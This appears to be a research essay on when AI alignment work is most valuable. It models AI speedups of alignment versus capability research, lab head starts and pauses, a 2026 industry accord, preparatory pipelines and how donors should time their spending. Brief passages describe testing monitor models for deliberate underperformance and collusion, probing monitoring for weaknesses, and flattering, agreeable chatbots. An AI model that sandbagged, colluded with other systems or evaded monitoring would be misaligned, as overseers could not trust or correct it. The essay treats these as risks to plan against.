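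Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to limit speed would collapse, because each lab gains by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a pledge can hold if breaking it would set off a race that both firms want to avoid, and if each can see what the other is doing. Real developers can respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's view, but they also have more than one rival and can hide much of what they do, which counts against it.

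### A head start as a budget of months

A developer with a three-month lead can pause just below the danger level for three months before the next developer catches up. In the running example, this adds 7.5 units if the whole field can use the leader's systems. Pausing for the same three months when the window opens would add only 0.25 units. If only the leader's own researchers have access, and they make up a quarter of the field, the later pause adds about 1.9 units.

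Actual head starts are small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a later essay in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has nevertheless postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If AI currently makes alignment research 1.7 times as fast, six weeks of work by the whole field produce about 0.2 units. The same six weeks just below the danger level would produce about 3.5 units.

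How a leader uses the delay can matter more than its length. When Gan limits the common rule to 12 months of delay, the risk falls from 75 to only 47 percent, because labs shift compute from capability research to customers. The single-lab plan in Gan's earlier paper also takes 12 extra months, but it puts the freed compute into safety research and lowers the risk to 2 percent.

A leader's head start may last longer than the current gap suggests, because followers keep up partly by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. If the leader slows down and keeps its new models private, followers have less to copy.

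The leader may also be able to regain lead time it has used up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. A leading American lab might have 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, enough to do research about 1.9 times as fast. After letting the Chinese lab catch up, it could regain a three-month lead in just over three months. But it couldn't regain its lead while waiting just below the danger level, since any further advance would take it past that level.

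People disagree about whether any available head start is long enough. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use them well. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) answers for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI doing some of the safety research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

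In the running example, the value of one or two extra years depends on the alignment multiplier. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the field would have 6 units without the extra time. Holding AI just below the danger level for that time adds 30 to 60 units and raises the chance of success from 26 percent to between 52 and 61 percent. If AI gives alignment research no help, the extra time raises it to only 28 to 30 percent. Amodei's optimism rests partly on AI labour, but he also thinks today's models are finally capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal by studying them.

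### Having to lead in order to wait

Only the leader has a head start that it can use up by stopping. If a developer in second place stops, AI reaches the danger level on the same date as before. The second developer's AI may also be much less useful for research. Suppose AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research equally, and a careful developer is three months behind the leader. When the leader's AI reaches the danger level and makes research 30 times faster, the careful developer's AI makes it only about twice as fast.

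This is the best argument for a careful developer to stay at the front, but speeding up to do so may shorten the window for everyone. When AI speeds up only alignment research, each month cut from the window removes 0.7 units. A three-month lead adds 7.5 units if the leader spends all of it just below the danger level and shares its systems with the whole field, which would justify shortening the window by up to ten months. If only the leader's own quarter of the field benefits, the limit is about 2.6 months. If the leader also has only an even chance of stopping, the limit is 1.3 months.

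The argument therefore depends on whether the developer would stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. There is some evidence that Anthropic will delay a model even if it loses ground by doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably given up much of a lead of several months. The same article objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the newer six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date. A rival deciding whether to slow down would also be unable to check a delay like this.

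A developer that races to stay in front may also make its rivals race harder. *Against racing to AGI* makes this argument about countries. It grants that racing may look like the better choice for a country whose opponent is certain to race, but argues that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races. A developer in second place could try to set an example by slowing down, but in the threshold model this gains time only if the leader slows down too.

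### What the White House Accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

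The accord also sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies may develop AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk by improving safety work, but it does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The auditors might have helped rivals trust each other, but Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

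Mynavi News reports that Amodei has since proposed a law requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research.

Such a rule would give alignment researchers better AI than capability researchers have. Suppose AI speeds up both kinds of research equally in the running example, models improve continuously, and every developer obeys the rule.

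| Wait before capability research can use a new model | Length of window | Units in the window | Total units | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2.0 | 6.0 | 26% |
| 14 days | 8 months | 2.8 | 6.8 | 28% |
| 75 days | 11 months | 4.7 | 8.7 | 31% |

The longer wait more than doubles the research done in the window, without any developer having to stop. But it works only if someone can tell safety research from capability research. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides which is which.

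## What work done before the window is worth

If AI does most of the alignment research shortly before it becomes dangerous, today's research may hardly matter. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes an argument of this kind, in which most of the relevant safety work happens at "crunch time". In the running example, once AI makes alignment research 30 times faster, the field can do a year of unaided work in 12 days.

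This swamping argument has some force in the threshold model, but less than the 12-day figure suggests. When AI speeds up only alignment research, the field finishes 21 units of work by the deadline, where a unit is a year of effort by the whole field. One more unit of preparatory work then raises the chance of success by 0.7 percentage points. Without AI help, the field would finish only 6 units, and the same extra unit would add 2.2 points. AI help therefore reduces the value of an early unit to about a third of what it would otherwise be. This happens because the total is three and a half times as large, and it doesn't depend on how fast the last units arrive.

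The 12 days do matter to anyone who can choose when to use a resource, such as donors, who can invest their money now and buy research with it later. Researchers mostly can't save their time this way, since taking this year off does not give them an extra year of work inside the window.

The argument also assumes that AI does not speed up capability research. If it speeds up both equally, the field finishes 6 units, and an extra early unit again adds 2.2 points. AI would still make alignment research 30 times faster by the end, but the field would spend only about a week at more than half that speed. If the alignment multiplier is only the square root of the capability multiplier, the extra unit adds 2.7 points, more than it would without AI help.

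The swamping argument depends on the ratio of the multipliers. Someone who gives even odds to AI speeding up only alignment and to AI speeding up both equally should value an early unit of research at about 1.5 points. Three-quarters of that value comes from the possibility that AI speeds up both, in which case the window yields little.

### Four kinds of preparatory work

Besides adding units, preparatory work can raise the alignment multiplier, lengthen the window, or complete steps that people have to take one after another at human speed. The table compares the kinds of work whose effect one can express in units.

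| Result of the preparatory work | Units added if AI speeds up only alignment | Gain in chance of success | Units added if AI speeds up both equally | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of research | 1.0 | 0.7 points | 1.0 | 2.2 points |
| An alignment multiplier 10 percent higher throughout the window | 1.7 | 1.1 points | 0.2 | 0.5 points |
| One more month just below the danger level | 2.5 | 1.6 points | 2.5 | 5.0 points |

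These results take different amounts of effort to achieve, so the table does not rank them, but it does show how much a given effort has to achieve. If AI speeds up only alignment research, a year of the field's effort is better spent on tools than on research if the tools raise the multiplier by more than 6 percent. If AI speeds up both equally, the tools have to raise it by more than 50 percent. In both cases, effort spent on a halt at the end of the window is more useful than research if it adds more than 12 days.

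Work that people must do in sequence does not fit the table, because more research of other kinds can't replace it. If alignment requires five years of such work and AI reaches the danger level at the end of year 6, the work has to start by the end of year 1. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, it reaches that level about four years and seven months into the example, so the work would have had to start about five months before the example begins.

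### Research that AI will not simply repeat

Early research counts in full only if the field would not have finished the same work anyway. In a reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model*, one reader suggested concentrating on three types of problem: those people must solve before they can use AI safely for research, those AI will be slow to speed up, such as conceptual questions and policy, and those that a few years of human effort might turn into problems AI can work on quickly. As an example of the last type, people could precisely define a good explanation of a model's behaviour, and AI could then search for explanations that fit the definition.

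David Demitri Africa made a similar case in 2026. He argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, but that it still takes a person to turn a vague worry into a precise question and judge whether the question captures the worry. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months, and concludes that funders should stop paying for people to run experiments and invest in senior researchers with good judgement. There is little evidence for such a sharp division, though AI's weak results at judging research proposals are consistent with it.

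Some research also has to come early because of what people plan to do next. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) points out that if people fully automate alignment research, building the AI that does it is the last alignment work they do. Its author doubts that people can do this well without first understanding the dangers they want to avoid. In Greenblatt's narrower plan, where 8 of the 20 units must come before the handover, the field falls two units short if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally. Two more early units, a tenth of the full threshold, would be enough for the plan to succeed.

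Human understanding may also affect how much people get out of AI. In the multiplicative picture, the output of AI researchers depends on how well human experts direct and judge them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that output in the window is proportional to the research people did beforehand. Adding a fifth early unit to the usual four then makes the window 25 percent more productive. The fifth unit adds 5.3 units to the total, counting itself, if AI speeds up only alignment research, and 1.5 if AI speeds up both equally. Either way, the total grows by a quarter, which raises the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points, so the swamping argument fails completely in this case.

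One reader reported a version of this effect. They found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer already, because they could then quickly spot convincing wrong answers. Another reader expected more from better methods of supervising AI, which would help every research area at once. In the model, such methods raise the soundness factor. If AI speeds up only alignment, raising the soundness of research in the window from 50 to 60 percent adds 1.7 sound units and 1.8 points.

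*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* makes the related point that how much work people can safely hand to AI depends on how well a cautious developer has prepared. Anyone who wants the plan to work would therefore want a lot of alignment research done in advance.

### Benchmarks, proposals and pipelines

Earlier work has already made some automated research possible. The AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* could reduce ten failures, including susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because public benchmarks for them already existed and gave the agents scores to improve. The agents would have had no such score for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

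Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI deception and loss of control, proposed more preparation of this sort in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025). Researchers could write up many well-defined experiments for AI to run later. This suits research that splits easily into parallel projects better than research in which each result determines the next step. Researchers could also develop measures of progress that are hard to cheat on, since they may have to choose between thousands of AI-written proposals with little time to understand each one.

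Hobbhahn also wants researchers to build pipelines that become more useful as soon as someone plugs in a new model. Suppose a developer wants to use a new model to monitor other AI systems. Before the model is ready, the developer would prepare tests for whether it deliberately underperforms, would collude with those systems, or is badly misaligned. The developer would also set up automated methods for finding weaknesses in the monitoring. If the model passes the tests, it could start work immediately.

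Speed matters because each generation of AI may be the best available for only a short time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* (2025) argues against waiting because fitting new systems into real projects causes delays. It quotes Greenblatt's estimate, which he calls quite optimistic, that AI would make research three times faster for one year and ten times faster for another. He thinks people might lose half the benefit to these delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, which would leave about six extra years' worth of progress.

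Suppose, in the running example, that AI speeds up only alignment research, but researchers take three months to put each improvement to use. The window then yields 11 units instead of 17. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, and capability researchers have no such delay, the window yields 0.7 units instead of 2. Preparation that removed the delay would raise the chance of success by 4.7 percentage points in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Removing the delay, unlike raising the multiplier by 10 percent, remains valuable when the window is short, because three months is then almost half of the window.

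Hobbhahn expects more capable AI to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer. A pipeline that lasts only one generation may still provide that head start, contrary to the swamping argument that preparation isn't worth doing if it will become obsolete.

Preparation can also help AI systems work together. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the "parallelization technology" that divides the work and combines the results. Teams of AI agents are one example. In the model, better coordination raises λ, the exponent that turns extra labour into extra speed. If AI labour for alignment grows thirtyfold over the two-year window, increasing λ from 0.5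 to 0.6 raises the yield from 5.3 to 6.6 units.

### Tools that help safety more than capability

Many tools that speed up alignment research would also speed up capability research. If the two multipliers start out equal and a tool raises both by 10 percent, the window still yields 2 units of alignment research but ends sooner. If the tool instead raises the alignment multiplier by 10 percent and the capability multiplier by 20 percent, the window yields about 1.8 units, so the field finishes less alignment research even though the tool helps each researcher who uses it.

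Abram Demski proposed in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that developers should treat making language models more useful for safety research than for capability research as a safety priority. He had found the models of the time helpful for programming but useless for his own work, which lies between mathematics and philosophy. They agreed with whatever he said, summarised his points back to him and usually got things wrong when they reasoned at length. Those models are obsolete, but the imbalance may remain, since most capability research still speeds up first in the January 2026 forecast of ten research areas.

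Demski mainly suggests pairing safety researchers with engineers who would build AI tools for them. The researchers would use the tools and report what went wrong. He thinks the researchers should have their own approach to alignment, other than getting AI to do it, because otherwise nobody would be working on the problem the tools are meant to help solve.

Demski also wanted a better way to correct a model than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A researcher would highlight a faulty passage and choose or write a correction. The system would propose a general rule to prevent similar mistakes and show examples of how its behaviour would change, so that the researcher could revise the rule before it took effect. Expert corrections would also build up a dataset on alignment research, which he thinks may be one of the things models lack. In the discussion, a reader mentioned a chatbot that already searches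 a collection of alignment articles before it answers.

Demski was writing about a particular kind of research, but another reader noted that many people who work on safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where general-purpose models help them as much as anyone. For these researchers, it matters more who gets the best models first. Hobbhahn suggests giving new systems to safety and security teams before others, which would raise the alignment multiplier relative to the capability multiplier without any new tool.

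### Agreements and other slow work

Preparation for a longer window includes drafting agreements to slow down, finding ways to verify them and persuading governments to consider them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is a detailed proposal of this type. It would replace the AI race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to allow more time for alignment (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo).

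Suppose an agreement made AI take ten years to cross the window in the running example, at a steady pace. The alignment multiplier would average 8.5, and the field would finish 89 units of work in total. The chance of success would be 65 percent whether AI would otherwise have sped up only alignment research or capability research too, because the agreement would set the pace of capability. If preparation made such an agreement one percentage point more likely, the chance of success would rise by 0.2 points when AI speeds up only alignment and by 0.4 points when it speeds up both.

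Ajeya Cotra, who has led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks preparation for a treaty has to start long before anyone can sign one. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she said it takes years for an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to become familiar enough that people think of it in a crisis. AI might then help negotiators find terms that both sides like, but people from both countries would still have to meet and agree. She generally recommends doing now the work that AI will be worst at later, especially work with a long lead time, such as stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

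Hobbhahn gives examples from inside AI companies. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can adapting a start-up's culture to handle dangerous technology. A safety method that needs a large training run may also have to compete for chips just when everyone wants them, so its supporters need to win over the company's leaders beforehand. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* adds that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election date set by the constitution.

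Research can also involve long sequences of steps. Cotra describes theoretical problems that need several major insights, each building on the one before. If a hundred AI systems work on such a problem, one of them finds the first insight and then all hundred start looking for the second. Adding copies therefore speeds up the work less than proportionally, but AI could still shorten the sequence by completing each step faster. The work has to start by a fixed date only if some steps stay at human speed.

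Starting such a sequence late can lower the chance of success much more than diverting researchers to start it on time. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that alignment depends on a five-year sequence of human work, and AI speeds up only alignment research. If nobody starts in time, the chance of success falls by almost 9 percentage points. A team of five working for five years uses 25 person-years, or about 0.015 research units at 1,700 person-years a unit. Fifty such teams, each trying a different sequence, would use about 0.7 units, which would otherwise have raised the chance of success by half a percentage point. But it is hard to know whether the necessary sequence is among the fifty.

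It may already be too late to start some work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading companies expect AI to build its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028, but a five-year project that starts now would finish at the end of 2031. Other preparation still has most of its value, even if the window has opened. If the alignment multiplier is 1.7 and follows the curve in the running example, more than 16 of the window's 17 units remain.

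### Ord on what to do early

Toby Ord considered the timing of such work in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy.

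Ord sets four considerations against this. Course setting means finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, and a correction helps more the earlier it comes. Self-improvement, such as training or better management, brings benefits for longer if people do it sooner. Growth means using labour now to have more of it later, and he thinks an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. He is least sure about this one, since the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

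He guessed that early research on a specific problem might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting might have ten times as much. In the running example, course setting is also worth more when done early, but not always by much. Suppose a review moves a tenth of the field from useless to useful work, making the field 10 percent more productive from then on. If AI speeds up only alignment research, the review adds 2.1 units at the start and 1.7 when the window opens. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, it adds 0.6 units at the start and only 0.2 when the window opens. Early course setting is therefore much more urgent if AI will not make up for a late change of direction.

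The benefit of growing the field depends on what people do once AI is doing much of the research. If each person directs a fixed number of AI systems, a field with 10 percent more people when the window opens finishes 1.7 more units of work during the window. If AI works alongside people without needing them, the extra people add only the 0.2 units they complete unaided.

When Ord wrote, surveys of experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His guess of a tenth applied to research done that far ahead of the danger, and it is probably too low for research done a few years ahead. He expected the best career advice to shift over time from building a movement to doing specialist technical work. By that reasoning, shorter timelines favour working directly on alignment now.

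He also allowed for some early technical research, because it can show which risks are real, attract academics and help with fundraising. The swamping argument does not apply to these indirect benefits, because it is only about the results of the research itself.

### A spending model with a warning

Cook and Corlouer built a model for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and has to decide how quickly to spend it. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers, and whatever is left earns a return. Research grows according to

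growth of research = x^η × R^α + λR

where x is spending on research per year and R is the stock of research so far. In this formula, η measures diminishing returns, α shows whether earlier research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and λ is the rate at which old research gains or loses relevance. Cook's best guesses are 0.3 for η, zero for α and −0.03 for λ. Doubling the spending then produces only 23 percent more new research, and the existing stock loses about 3 percent of its value a year.

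Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. This S-shaped curve works like a blurred threshold. A funder with little money does best to save until it has enough to reach the steep part, while a richer funder should spend quickly to get there.

The model can include a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close, after which the funder spends some of the remaining money on last-minute work. With six months' warning and 10 percent of the money, the outcome is 36 percent better by the model's measure than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money, it is 56 percent better. Cook and Corlouer were surprised to find that the alarm also makes it best to spend faster beforehand, possibly because they assume earlier research makes work after the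 alarm more productive. In their model, doubling the research completed by the time of the alarm raises later output by 23 percent.

But they also assume that extra spending after the alarm produces very little extra research. They set η to 0.05, so doubling spending increases research by less than 4 percent. They expected panic and secrecy, with only a few researchers inside the leading company able to do useful work. This is almost the opposite of a window in which AI makes alignment research 30 times faster. They suggest that anyone who expects powerful AI assistants should use a higher η after the alarm.

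The economist Phil Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found errors serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. One is that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the units used to count the money, which should make no difference. Suppose the funder spends $800 million a year on research. Lowering η from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the research this buys by 81 percent if the money is counted in millions (800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4), but increases it by 6 percent if the money is counted in billions.

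Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error does not affect them. He planned to keep the same η throughout and multiply later research by a constant, which would play the same role as the alignment multiplier. He also accepted that if there are many good ways to spend money after an alarm, the main results probably overstate how much to spend before it.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose a funder knows the timetable in the running example, earns no return on savings and wants as much research as possible. With a multiplier of a, the best rate of spending is proportional to

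a^(1/(1 − η))

With η at Cook's value of 0.3, the funder should spend 129 times as fast when the multiplier is 30 as when it is 1. The funder would spend 67 percent of the money in the first four years if AI gave no help, 47 percent if AI sped up both kinds of research equally, and 7 percent if AI sped up only alignment.

Trammell also pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond. If other donors are certain to spend heavily during the window, an additional donor may do more good by spending earlier. Cook thought treating the community as one funder was still a reasonable approximation, because its members share a goal.

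### Whether donors should wait

Donors had the same argument in 2026. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, discusses the case for waiting to give most philanthropic money away until AI is rapidly improving itself. Investments in AI could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. AI workers would also remove the need to hire people, which now makes it hard for organisations to expand. Donors could direct AI workers towards interpretability, for example, or neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics.

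*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the grantmaker Manifund, reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029. It argues for 30 to 50 percent. These figures happen to be close to the 7 and 47 percent in the simple case above. Neither side bases its figures on multipliers, and both discuss philanthropy as a whole, but a disagreement about the ratio alone could produce a gap this large.

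On investment returns, Manifund argues that other donors already hold AI shares. A donor with a billion dollars might provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If everyone's investments grew tenfold, that donor would later have ten billion dollars, but others would be giving a trillion a year. This argument assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of each year's funding. In the threshold model, it depends on their share of all the research done by the deadline, so being a large donor in a year with little funding helps only because the first money in any year buys the most.

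Diminishing returns are a better objection to waiting for investments to grow. With Cook's value for η, ten times as much money buys only twice as much research in a year, and a hundred times as much money buys four times as much research. MacAskill could answer that returns will diminish less once donors can buy AI labour instead of competing for a few hundred experts. If that labour is for sale, waiting would be more attractive.

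Cotra is not certain that it will be. A company with a large lead might keep its best models to itself, or the price of computing power might rise beyond what a foundation can pay. She suggests that funders protect themselves by owning chips or shares that would rise in value with the price of computing power. A foundation might also react too slowly. At Open Philanthropy, a proposal usually starts with a junior employee and passes through two to four layers of approval, which would not suit a decision to spend a billion dollars quickly. She recommends that funders start testing now which of their grantees' work AI can do, and spend more on AI labour as it improves.

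Both sides accept that some money has to be spent early. MacAskill thinks spending that prepares donors to give more effectively later often looks like the best use of money. Manifund agrees, but thinks most ordinary grants already do this, because organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) makes the same point about groups that hope to influence policy, which may need years to build a reputation with politicians, journalists and AI companies. Because new donors may not be ready before crunch time, it argues that existing donors should give now.

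Part of the disagreement is about what the money is for. Manifund notes that MacAskill sees a wide range of possible futures even if humanity survives, and puts more weight on reaching the best of them than on preventing extinction. That makes it more reasonable to save money until donors can see more clearly what will shape the future. A donor who mainly wants to reach the research threshold has less reason to wait, because money left unspent when AI reaches the danger level has funded no research.

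MacAskill's worry about his own argument is that donors may learn to give away large sums well only by trying things in the real world, one after another. No amount of AI labour would shorten that process. Forethought says small donors have less reason to wait in any case.
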